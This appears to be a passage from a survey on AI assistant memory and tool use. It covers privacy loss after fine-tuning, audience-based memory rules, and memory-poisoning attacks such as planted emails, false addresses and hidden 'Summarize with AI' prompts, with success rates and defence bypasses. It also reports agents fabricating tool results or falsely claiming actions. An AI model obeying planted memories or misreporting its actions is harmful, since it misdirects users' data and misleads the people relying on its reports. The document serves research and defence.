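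Such gains may not carry over to other tests. On *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that serve several people, the Nemotron model that Tamber and colleagues had trained had a violation rate of 76.2%, against 24.8% for a strong general-purpose model. *PiSAs* attributes the difference mainly to the trained model's small size.

### Fine-tuning that weakens discretion

Companies that build assistants often fine-tune an existing model, training it further on examples of the work it will do. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that this can lead a model to start disclosing personal information in the wrong setting, even when the examples contain no privacy violations.

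The researchers wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful responses. In one, the assistant searches the user's emails and files for whatever it needs. In the other, it asks permission first. They then fine-tuned copies of six models, five from OpenAI and one from Meta, on one type of response or the other.

The fine-tuned models were tested on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios in which a model must decide whether to share something. Those that had learned to help without asking lost 70.2% of their accuracy on average. At that rate, a model that had chosen correctly in 90 of 100 scenarios would now do so in about 27. The models that had learned to ask first lost less than 1.5%, so the cause was the content of the training examples rather than fine-tuning itself. The examples had taught the models to treat any information within reach as available for use,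 and the models did so outside the office too.

The average loss on CIMemories was much smaller, at 15%. This figure is more relevant to memory, although Goel and colleagues scored each response as a whole as private or not, instead of using Violation@n.

Ordinary training data had similar effects on PrivacyLens. The table shows the relative loss of accuracy for two models.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
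|---|---|---|
| Empathetic conversations | 24.3% | 20.4% |
| The same, with irrelevant facts about the user's background | 33.3% | 22.1% |
| Customer support | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Code that prints its internal variables | 20.2% | 18.8% |

School mathematics problems caused no measurable loss. The result for code is the most surprising, since code involves no people. Goel and colleagues suspect that a model that learns to print every variable may come to treat personal facts the same way.

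A company could easily miss the change, because after training on the empathetic or customer-support data, the models' scores on a test of harmful agent behaviour moved by at most 2%, and their scores on common-sense questions held steady or improved. Privacy test results for the original model are also weak evidence of how well the fine-tuned model protects privacy.

The researchers also examined the internal layers of Meta's Llama-3-8B. Before fine-tuning, a preference for the private option emerged only in the last layers of the network, but afterwards those layers favoured disclosure. The model's handling of common-sense questions barely changed. This analysis used 50 scenarios and one small model, so the findings may not apply to larger ones.

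In GPT-4o-mini, training on empathetic conversations caused a loss of 24.3%, which fell to 14.9% when the 10% of training examples that pushed hardest against privacy were removed. Training on examples of helping without asking caused a loss of 98.1%, which fell to 65% when half of them were replaced with examples of asking first. Neither remedy restored the original behaviour. The newest model in the study was GPT-4.1, from 2025, and it is unknown whether later models are as fragile.

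### What users expect memory to do

Many users would object to deleting all memories, even though it would prevent these leaks. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* reports interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States, seven of whom welcomed an assistant that remembered information about their disability or body between conversations. It spared them from explaining again that they use a wheelchair or cannot see the screen. The paper argues that memory is an accessibility feature for people who type slowly.

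The same people disliked it when an assistant used a fact outside the task they had shared it for. One had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things in the morning. From then on, every reminder to drink water came with advice to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. The interviewer, who is also disabled, described an assistant that mentioned her typing speed in unrelated emails. CIMemories measures this kind of failure.

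Two participants judged whether a remembered fact belonged in a reply by asking whether it was relevant to the current task. One of them also wanted the assistant to say where the fact came from and why it was using it. When drafting a message to the landlord, the assistant might tell the tenant, "I mentioned your depression because you told me about it in April". The tenant could then remove the sentence, provided that the assistant shows the draft before sending it.

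Participants also differed in whom they thought they were telling. Six thought mainly of the assistant, which they believed would not judge them, and spoke to it more freely than to people. Three thought mainly of the company that stores the conversations, and told the assistant less than they would tell someone they trusted. One participant, who was quickly rejected for an internship at a company that makes an assistant, wondered whether the company had looked at their chats.

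The interviewer proposed a control on each message that would let users choose whether the assistant remembered it. Four of the eight participants who discussed the idea turned it down. One explained that it was impossible to define in advance when a fact would be relevant. When the tenant mentions the diagnosis in April, nobody knows that a letter to the landlord will follow in May.

With only twelve participants, many of them experienced with technology, the study cannot show how common these views are. But their reasoning closely fits contextual integrity, because they judged each use of a fact by its purpose and recipient rather than by whether the fact was public or private.

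### Deciding before the model reads

One safeguard is a filter that checks the message after the model writes it. In the *PiSAs* tests, two such filters cut violations to about 6%, but completeness fell from 97.0% to 74.6% with one and 77.9% with the other.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, argues that such a check comes too late because the model has already read the forbidden fact. A filter that removes the diagnosis before the letter goes out would prevent most of the harm to the tenant. But the filter has to recognise the diagnosis however it is worded, and could miss a hint. Liu therefore keeps the fact out of the context window, as the clinic's access gate does with documents.

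Liu's design records who was present when the assistant learned each fact. This group is the fact's audience, Aud(m), and always includes the user. When the assistant takes part in a later conversation with viewers V, the memory system supplies the fact m only if

V ⊆ Aud(m)

The assistant can use a remembered private fact only if everyone now present was in the original audience. Suppose a tenant discusses a broken boiler in a group chat with the landlord and a flatmate, Sam. The assistant can use that fact later when it talks to Sam alone. If the tenant and Sam then discuss moving out between themselves, the assistant does not mention their plan in any conversation that includes the landlord. When the system cannot tell who is present, it supplies only public facts.

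*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) extends the rule to summaries and exceptions. If the system combines the boiler discussion and the plan to move into one indivisible summary, it can share that summary only with people in both audiences, here the tenant and Sam. The user can also grant one further audience access to a specific fact. Summaries do not inherit this grant, so if the user later revokes it, no summary containing the fact remains available to the wider audience.

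Liu tested the extended design on 10,000 computer-generated histories of group conversations. No forbidden fact entered any of 200,000 context windows, while a search that ignored audiences put at least one into 82% of its windows. The rule guarantees the first result if the list of people present is correct, so the test confirms that the software follows the rule.

The rule's effect on finding useful memories was less predictable. The design's top five results included 97.2% of the evidence that the people present were entitled to see. The search that ignored audiences found only 67.4%, because similar facts about other people took up places in the results. Keeping a separate memory for each conversation found 74.0%. A simpler method, which ranks all the facts and then removes the forbidden ones before the model reads them, also reached 97.2%, so the benefit comes from applying the audience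 rule before the model reads the facts.

The rule is too strict in some cases. If the tenant tells Sam and the landlord separately about a new job, the assistant cannot mention it when all three talk, although they all know. Liu accepts this because working out who knows what would require guesses about content and could cause leaks again. The rule is also based on individuals rather than roles, so the assistant would withhold the diagnosis from a new doctor at the same surgery who was not in the original audience, even though medical norms may favour sharing it.

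In other cases the rule is too lax. If Sam heard about the tenant's depression in a late-night talk between friends, the rule would let the assistant raise it when Sam and the tenant discuss the electricity bill, because the same people are present. Of the five parameters in contextual integrity, the rule checks only the recipient. It also depends on identifying the recipient correctly, so if the system mistakes the landlord's address for Sam's, it will apply the rule to the wrong person.

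Liu's design, like the clinic's gate, has a larger gap because it does not cover what the assistant may send after the rule admits a fact. When the tenant asks in private for the letter about the late rent, the tenant is the only viewer, so the rule admits every fact in memory, including the diagnosis.

A stricter version could count the landlord as a viewer as soon as the tenant asks for a letter. That would keep out the diagnosis, but also the salary and anything else the tenant had told only the assistant. Most of what CIMemories tests is information of this kind, and the rule would turn the choice between sharing everything and sharing nothing into a fixed setting. The tenant could approve the necessary facts one at a time, but a CIMemories task needs nearly seven on average, and the tenant would have to approve a new set for each new recipient.

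## False memories planted by outsiders

The tenant had told the assistant about the diagnosis that appeared in the letter to the landlord. But an assistant that reads email and web pages can also save text from strangers. A stranger can deliberately write text for it to save, which security researchers call *memory poisoning*.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, give the example of an email that misstates the user's wishes about invoices. Suppose a freelance tenant has the assistant send out invoices, then asks it to summarize an inbox containing a stranger's email, which claims that the tenant wants every invoice copied to a particular address. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory may save the claim as the tenant's preference and copy in the stranger on every later invoice, long after the email has left the context window.

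This works only if the assistant stores the claim, a later request retrieves it, and the model acts on it. The attacker only has to send the email, and needs no access to the memory or to later conversations. In an interview for *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security company Conscia contrasts this with ordinary prompt injection, whose effect typically disappears when the conversation ends.

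The planted text doesn't have to contain an instruction. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, describe an email that gives a false new address for a colleague. When the user later asks the agent to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. A model that ignored every instruction in outside text could still save the false address, because colleagues do change addresses. Antipov (2026), in *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам*, reports a similar email attack on the agent OpenClaw, in which a model trained to ignore outside instructions still saved false data in 49% of cases.

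### One email over five sessions

Yang and colleagues divide an agent's work into sessions, each with one task and a fresh context window. The user's request in session t is xₜ, the full record of the session is τₜ, and the memory after the session is Mₜ.

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

As in Du's equations, U updates the memory, but here only once per session, after it ends. For a new request, the retrieval function ρ selects entries cₜ from the memory as the previous session left it. An email that the agent reads in session 1 can therefore affect the agent through memory from session 2 onwards. If the agent obeys the email during session 1, that is ordinary prompt injection, which MemoryDojo counts separately.

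The invoice email might play out as follows.

| Session | Request | Poisoned entries retrieved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise the inbox | None | The system saves the false preference |
| 2 | Invoice client A | The original entry | The stranger gets a copy, and the system saves a note of how the agent sent the invoice |
| 3 | Find a train to Leeds | None | Normal |
| 4 | Invoice client B | The original entry and the note | The stranger gets a copy |
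| 5 | Remind client A to pay | The note | Only client A gets the reminder |

*Persistence* means the original entry comes back, as in session 2. *Propagation* means an entry written or altered later comes back, such as the note in session 5. Both happen in session 4. The next table shows MemoryDojo's measures for this run alone, and then for this run combined with a second run of the same length in which the system never saves the claim.

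| Measure | What it counts | One run | Two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion rate | Runs with the claim in memory after session 1 | 1/1 = 100% | 1/2 = 50% |
| Retrieval rate | Later sessions that retrieve the claim | 3/4 = 75% | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| Persistence only | Share of those retrievals with only the original entry | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Propagation only | Share with only later entries | 1/3 | 1/3 |
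| Persistence and propagation | Share with both | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Behavioural reach over tasks | Later sessions in which the attacker's aim succeeds | 2/4 = 50% | 2/8 = 25% |
| Behavioural reach over runs | Runs with at least one such session | 1/1 = 100% | 1/2 = 50% |

Reach over runs estimates the chance that a poisoned memory ever has an effect, and reach over tasks estimates how often it has one. The task measures pool all later sessions, so a run of 60 sessions influences them far more than a run of five.

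### Five memory systems compared

MemoryDojo consists of 155 runs, each with 3 to 60 tasks, in four domains: office work, travel, banking and the workplace chat service Slack. In 93 runs all the tasks come from one domain, and in 31 they come from all four. The other 31 repeat the mixed runs with a memory that already holds about 48 ordinary conversations. The attack text appears once, usually in a tool result in the first session. The attacker has one goal in each domain, such as a $10 transfer to a particular account.

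The table shows the results, as percentages, for the single-domain runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The last column gives reach over runs for attack texts that another model adapted to each memory system.

| Memory system | Insertion | Retrieval | Reach over tasks | Reach over runs | Reach over runs, adapted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 45.7 | 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 24.7 | 30.1 |
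| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 16.7 | 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 14.5 | 39.8 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 38.7 | 66.7 |

Most of the differences come from what each system does with a session after it ends. A-MEM turns the session into a note that can keep much of the original text and links it to related notes, so the false claim stays almost intact and is retrieved often. Memora extracts short facts but keeps links to the sessions they came from, so a search that finds a harmless fact can also retrieve the session that contains the attack.

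Mem0 saves only the facts that a model extracts, and in about two runs in five the claim was lost in extraction. Graphiti stores the whole session, but its search returns only the relationships it has extracted between people and things. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the attack text word for word, but the text did not appear in the search results.

Letta shows why both kinds of reach matter. The attack affected fewer runs with Letta than with Graphiti but about twice the share of tasks. Letta places a small core memory in front of every request, so a false claim stored there can influence nearly everything the agent does afterwards. In the mixed runs, the share of tasks affected stayed at about 15% with Letta, even when more than 30 tasks had passed since the attack, but fell with the other four systems.

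Poisoned entries also multiplied. Depending on the system, a later copy was among the results in 18% to 40% of retrievals with the original attack texts and in 37% to 63% with the adapted texts. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries with the same instruction can make that instruction look like established practice.

The model mattered as much as the memory system. The next table gives reach over tasks for the adapted texts, again as percentages.

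| Memory system | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 33.9 |
| Graphiti | 9.3 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Letta | 46.3 | 4.9 | 35.3 | 15.1 |
| Mem0 | 21.0 | 2.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| Memora | 29.8 | 48.7 | 38.8 | 31.7 |

Graphiti had the lowest reach with every model, but the order of the others varied by model. The comparison between models is rough because the attack texts were adapted using Luna and may suit it best. Retrieving the attack text didn't guarantee that the model would act on it. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the text for every later task, but the model acted on it in only 15.1% of them.

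Torres and colleagues found similar differences when they tested five memory designs with four models. The agents stored about 98% of the false claims, and only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform what they save, fell below 100%. ExpeL stores past attempts at tasks as examples instead of facts about the user. Its agents acted on planted memories least often, in 28% to 63% of cases depending on the model, probably because models give examples less weight than facts. But ExpeL was also by far the most vulnerable to ordinary prompt injection, which succeeded 92% of the time, so its design is not safer overall.

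### Agents that save and recall freely

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) identify four ways outside text can enter an agent's memory. It can tell the agent to save something. It can look useful enough for the model to save under a general instruction to remember relevant information. It can survive when the harness compacts a long conversation. Finally, some agents save a completed task as a reusable procedure, which may include a step the attacker added. An agent that refines its procedures may then treat each error-free run as confirmation that the step belongs there.

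The researchers ran 3,240 test cases on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, using the same model for both. HERMES stored the attacker's instruction or claim in 66.7% of cases and OpenClaw in 34.3%. The agent's behaviour in a later session reflected the stored content in 64.7% of those cases with HERMES and 17.4% with OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw.

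Both systems used the same model, so the gap comes from their design. HERMES has looser rules about what to save, and it compacts its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also places the saved memory in the system prompt of every new session, whereas OpenClaw's agent has to call a search tool. The difference was largest for plain false statements with no instruction to save them, of which HERMES stored 64.5% and OpenClaw 8.3%.

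Saving and recalling freely also helps an agent with long tasks, so restricting either makes the agent somewhat less useful. The exact rates may not carry over to other models, because Dash and colleagues tested only GPT-OSS-120B. They also gave the agent emails, chat messages and web pages as text already labelled as untrusted, whereas a deployed agent would fetch them itself.

### Memories that lie dormant

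A false memory can go unused until the user raises a related subject. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested false preferences or beliefs, which affect what an assistant writes, separately from false rules about actions, such as where to upload files. The first two columns of figures show how often a model with a memory tool saved the false entry. The last two show how often it followed a false entry already in its context window when the user asked about a related subject.

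| Model | Preference saved | Action rule saved | Preference followed | Action rule followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a false rule about actions, but followed one 60% of the time once it was in memory. A model that is good at refusing suspicious entries may offer much less protection if an entry gets in another way, such as through a separate program that manages the memory.

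The largest difference came from whether the later request was related to the false memory. A memory manager retrieved the false entry for 90% to 98% of related requests, but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. When the researchers combined all the stages, false preferences succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of related conversations, depending on the model, and false action rules in 3.0% to 66.0%. For unrelated requests, neither kind succeeded more than 5% of the time. The false invoice rule could therefore go unnoticed for months if a tenant asked only about trains.

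An agent may also appear safe because nothing has given it a reason to act. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested 29 hosted model versions from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with a planted compliance rule telling the agent to forward emails to an outside address. Three sessions after reading the rule, the agent had to draft a status email. Eighteen of the 29 sent the attacker an email in at least one run, and seven did so in at least nine runs out of ten.

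GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never emailed the attacker in 40 runs each, but the user had asked only for a draft, and these models almost never sent any email. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send it, GPT-5.4 also sent it to the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in five and Haiku in six.

Leong's set-up made it easy for the agent to store the rule, because the user asked it to find and save compliance rules, and two of the three documents it could search came from the attacker. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what models do with a stored rule than of how often they would save one. The results come from a corrected version dated October 2026, which replaced earlier figures that were too low because of a fault in the memory tool.

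### When correct memories are already there

In MINJA, an attack that Dong and colleagues published in 2025, the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent with a shared memory, such as one used by hospital staff. The attacker asks a series of questions that lead the agent to save a false note saying that one patient's records are now under another patient's number. A colleague who later asks about the first patient receives the second patient's data. Dong and colleagues reported storing the false link over 95% of the time and getting wrong answers over 70% of the time on most datasets. These success rates are among the highest published, but they come from tests that began with an empty memory.

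Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack with 50 wordings of the false link. When the memory started empty, the attack produced the wrong answer 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. The rates fell to 6.7% and zero when the memory started with six correct entries, two of them about the targeted patient.

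The agent's search returned the three entries whose spelling was closest to the question. With GPT-4o-mini, correct entries about the same patient mostly displaced the false one from the results. With Llama, the search still returned the false entry almost every time, but the model followed the correct entries. When the search returned ten entries instead of three, the attack succeeded 38% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 27% with Llama.

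The re-test shows that a rate above 95% can depend heavily on an empty memory. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues also expect real hospital systems, with millions of records, to be much harder to attack. Their experiment is too small to establish this, since it used one pair of patients, one question and two older models. Many current memory systems also search by meaning instead of spelling, so they might retrieve different entries.

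MemoryDojo gives some support for the general point. When the memory already held about 48 conversations, the attack reached at most 5.3% of tasks in any system, and its reach in Letta fell to zero. But with Memora, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45.2% of runs.

Existing memories protected some systems better than others. In the single-domain runs, Yang and colleagues also moved the adapted attack text from the first session to the middle of the run. The attack's reach over tasks fell from 46.3% to 6.7% in Letta but rose slightly in Mem0, from 21.0% to 25.0%.

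### Attempts outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to plant memories for commercial gain. Microsoft (2026) reported hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. The button's link contains a pre-filled prompt with an instruction for the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The assistant may receive this prompt as the user's own message, in which case it would not help to train the model to give web pages less authority than users.

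Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These are counts of attempts, so they don't show how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants saved the entry, or whether anyone received worse advice as a result. Help Net Security's *That "summarize with AI" button might be manipulating you* also refers to observed attempts. Schneier's *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* quotes Microsoft's warning about a possible harm, that compromised assistants "can" give subtly biased recommendations about health, finance and security.

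There is better evidence that real products will save planted text. Pulipaka and colleagues tried some of their attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22. These rates are higher than an ordinary attacker could expect, because the researchers had selected attacks that worked in earlier tests. The trials also tested only whether the assistants saved the memory, not whether it later harmed a user.

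Other warnings are based less on observed harm. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, which sets out what an attacker could do rather than recording an actual attack. In it, hidden text on a web page becomes a "fact" that an agent trusts in unrelated tasks weeks later.

### Source labels, checks and user review

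Detectors for ordinary prompt injection catch only some poisoned memories. They miss more when the text looks harmless, as in the email about a colleague's new address, where only the source is suspicious. The best of the four detectors that Dash and colleagues tested flagged 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as an instruction to remember something, but 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Adapting it to memory attacks did not help. Torres and colleagues found a wider gap using ChatGPT as the detector, which flagged 85% of payloads that gave orders but 6% of those that made polite requests or false statements.

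A memory system could therefore record where each entry came from. Dash and colleagues recommend this, along with rules that give less weight to entries from untrusted sources, but they did not test it. The label needs to stay with the information when a model summarises or merges entries. In Kwon's experiments with uncertain claims, models dropped many labels written in the text when they compressed notes, which suggests that source labels written there would often be lost too. Software could instead keep the source in a separate field that the model cannot rewrite. An entry merged from two others would need the label of the less trusted one.

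Propagation makes this harder. When the agent copies the stranger in on client A's invoice, the new note describes something the agent did at the tenant's request. If the system labels that note as trustworthy, the attack now appears to come from a trusted source. To prevent this, the system would have to apply the untrusted label to everything the agent saves after reading a poisoned entry. Since agents read outside text in many sessions, much of the memory might soon carry that label, which would then do little to separate good entries from bad.

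Another defence checks entries before the system saves them. Torres and colleagues built one with three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a language model scores each candidate from 0 to 1 for its future utility, the trustworthiness of its information, its type and its origin. The system saves the entry if

0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust > 0.4 and type × (1 − origin) < 0.6

An instruction has a type score of 1.0, a preference 0.5 and contact information 0.1. An email from an untrusted sender has an origin score of 0.2. Suppose the model rates the invoice rule as essential (1.0) but its information as untrustworthy (0). The first sum is 0.6, which passes. If the model classes the rule as an instruction, the second product is 0.8 and the system rejects it, but if the model classes it as a preference, the product is 0.4 and the system saves it. The attacker chooses the wording, so they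 can present an instruction as a preference. A false new address, which counts as contact information, scores only 0.08.

In the tests, this level still let through at least 70% of the attacks with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strictest level uses seven criteria and a second model that looks for signs that the first was manipulated. It let through 15% of attacks on average with three of the models, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B. A further check on retrieved memories brought the overall success rate of attacks below 12% for the three models and to 20% for Llama. The agents' answers on a simulated working week became only slightly less accurate. But Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and did not test attackers who knew about the defence.

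Knowing the defence can make an attack much more effective. Pulipaka and colleagues improved a system prompt that warned models against saving memories from outside text. With this prompt, Kimi-K2.6 saved 6.2% of the false preferences, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to the defence.

A check can also reject everything or trust the wrong entries. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate memory a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, which would leave the assistant without a memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, 54 of them poisoned. Every accepted entry received the highest score, so a later filter based on the same scores would not have removed any.

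Leong tested a defence that removes the tool an agent uses to recall stored facts. Of six defences tested on nine open models, it was the only one that blocked the attack reliably, reducing the success rate to zero on eight of the models. However, it also gives up much of the benefit of memory. In further tests, three models got round it by finding the attacker's original document again, and the attack succeeded in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs. Removing a poisoned memory therefore helps less if the agent can still reach its source.

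User review can catch errors that these checks miss, because the tenant knows whether they asked for invoices to be copied to a stranger. An assistant could show the proposed entry and its source before saving it: "Remember that you want invoices copied to this address? This comes from an email you received today." Review works less well for facts the user cannot judge, such as a colleague's new address, unless the user checks with the colleague. It also becomes tiresome if the assistant asks about every entry.

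Reviewing the memory afterwards is harder, because the list a user can inspect may be incomplete. Deleting the original entry may not be enough. In the MemoryDojo runs with A-MEM and adapted attack texts, 63% of poisoned retrievals included at least one later copy. If a tenant found and deleted the false preference, the note about client A's invoice could still be in memory, and the agent might follow it as an example.

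## Reports of tool results and actions that never happened

In the attacks on memory, the agent actually sent the invoice to a stranger. An agent can also report work it never did, even without an attacker. Retrieval can lead an assistant to make unsupported statements about a document, and an assistant with tools can also make false reports about its calls, their results and its own actions.

Suppose the tenant writes, "Has my desk shipped? If not, cancel the order." The assistant has one tool that looks up an order by its number and another that cancels an order. The tenant did not give the number, so the assistant should search for it or ask. If the model makes up a plausible number instead, it has invented a *parameter*, a value that a tool call passes to the software. The lookup may then return someone else's order, and the assistant would accurately report that order's details as if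 they were the tenant's.

The model can also invent a *result*, telling the tenant that the desk shipped on Monday when the lookup never ran or returned nothing usable. It can write "I've cancelled your order" without calling the cancellation tool, or after the tool has returned a message that the warehouse has already packed the desk. A tenant who believes the order is cancelled may buy another desk and end up with two.

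*ToolFailBench* (2026), a test that classifies such failures, also counts answers in which the model ignores a tool's result and gives a value it probably learned in training.

### Invented parameters

Some invented parameters do little harm, because the tool rejects any call that breaks its format. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested agents in a harness that did not show them the parameter names. Some models guessed, writing "duration" where the calendar tool expected "duration_minutes", and the call failed. In a re-run that showed the names, the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

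A wrong value in the right format is more dangerous. Gurram changed one value in an agent's first tool call, for example from London to Manchester, and compared the outcome with an unaltered run of the same model on the same task. Over 1,085 such pairs, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among the pairs in which the altered run made at least one call and no call failed the format check, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Agents rarely noticed that the result was for the wrong city and tried again. Because Gurram changed the value after the model had written its call, the experiment does not measure how often models invent wrong values.

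### Answers written before the tool has run

In the same altered runs, Gurram counted how often 13 models reported a tool result without running any tool. The revised version of the April 2026 paper gives rates from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the others were between 6.5% and 18%. The true rates are probably higher, because a rule-based program counted the cases and missed about a third of those that a language-model judge flagged. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

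The harness was partly the cause. It instructed models to write a line naming a tool to call, wait for the result, and write a line beginning "Final Answer" when they had finished. But nothing made the model stop after naming the tool, so it could write the final answer in the same output, based on a predicted result. The harness then accepted the final answer and ended the run without calling the tool.

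In the desk example, the model would request the lookup and then immediately write that the desk shipped on Monday. The tenant would receive that message, but the lookup would never happen. The nine commercial models had 469 runs without a tool call, and in 462 of those runs the model had written both a tool request and a final answer in one output.

A developer can prevent this by cutting off the model's output after each tool request, or by rejecting a final answer that arrives while a request is still pending. Many models also have a built-in format for tool calls, which separates them from ordinary text. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in Gurram's harness and in 93.5% with its built-in format. The fabrication rates therefore depend on both the model and the harness, and the same model could do much better in another product.

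Using simulated tools does not seem to cause the problem. In a pilot with other tasks, four OpenAI models gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

Fabricated answers of this kind can score well under lax grading. On undisturbed tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when a program checked its answers for words from a reference text. The references described the tasks without giving the correct values, so naming the right city was often enough to pass. When Gurram checked the calls and compared the values with what the tools would have returned, the score was 5.6%.

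### When the tool returns nothing usable

A model can also invent a result after the tool has run and failed. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this in September with 1,024 items, eight for each combination of 16 subject areas and eight types of failure. Each item requires an exact value that only a tool can supply, such as the balance of a fictional account or the status of a flight. The harness forced the model to call the tool, and every call returned the same unusable result, so retrying could not help.

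A second model gave each response one of four labels. Suppose the order lookup returns the status "#Zx!!":

- An *honest report* says that the order service returned something unreadable.
- An *unfaithful refusal* gives a false reason, such as "I'm not able to look up orders", when the tool exists to do exactly that.
- A *hedged* response gives a value but warns that it may be wrong.
- A *fabrication* gives a value without a warning. The model may have invented it ("shipped on Monday") or may repeat the unusable text as if it were the answer.

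The main measure is the *dishonest rate*, the share of responses that are fabrications or unfaithful refusals:

DR = (N_F + N_U) / N

Here N is the number of responses, N_F the number of fabrications and N_U the number of unfaithful refusals. The analysis covers 688 of the items. In the other 336, the question asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so a refusal on those grounds would be accurate.

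The dishonest rate was 14.1% with a short prompt, like those in deployed products, that told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Almost all of the dishonest responses were fabrications. The rate was 10.2% with a neutral prompt that left out this instruction. The table breaks down both rates by type of failure.

| What the tool returned | Status it gave | Neutral prompt | Product-style prompt |
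|---|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | OK | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Unreadable text | OK | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | OK | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| A response without the necessary field | OK | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| No data | OK | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Data cut off before the value | OK | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error | Error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Time limit exceeded | Error | 1.2% | 0.0% |

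When the tool signalled an error, the model almost always reported it honestly. It misreported results mainly when the tool reported success but returned a useless value, which the model had to recognise on its own. The overall rate of 14.1% is an average over eight equally common types of failure, so a product whose tools mostly return proper error messages should have a much lower rate.

The 45.3% includes answers that merely repeat the placeholder, such as "Your balance is [REDACTED]", which would fool fewer people than an invented sum. But the model hardly ever warned that a value might be unreliable. Only one of 5,111 responses across the study was labeled "hedged".

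Sethi and colleagues then added an instruction to the product-style prompt. Before answering, the model had to write the retrieval status as "OK" or "FAILED", choosing "FAILED" whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. This cut the dishonest rate from 14.1% to 0.87%, or six of 688 responses. With two other prompts, which told the model to check the result but gave it no such label for a failure, the rates were 4.5% and 6.5%.

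This is probably because the product-style prompt includes an instruction to answer but none for when the model can't. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine frameworks (software kits for building agents) and found that none covered tool failure. When they added the status line to three of these prompts, the dishonest rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI (tested on half the subject areas), from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents. These rates are still several times the 0.87% that the researchers achieved with their own prompt.

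Software can also read the status line. More than 99% of the responses marked "FAILED" were honest reports, while 46% to 49% of those without the line contained a fabrication.

All these tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. The researchers ran three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with only the neutral prompt, the product-style prompt and one that told the model to verify the result. All three fabricated more with the product-style prompt than with the neutral one, by 6 to 17 percentage points, and less with the verification prompt. The researchers didn't test the status line on these models, so its effect beyond Gemini 2.5 Flash is unknown. Every item involved a failed tool, so the tests don't show whether the instruction would make a model reject good results. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from the same family as the main model, and a single human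 annotator checked only 30 of its labels.

### Partial results and pressure from the user

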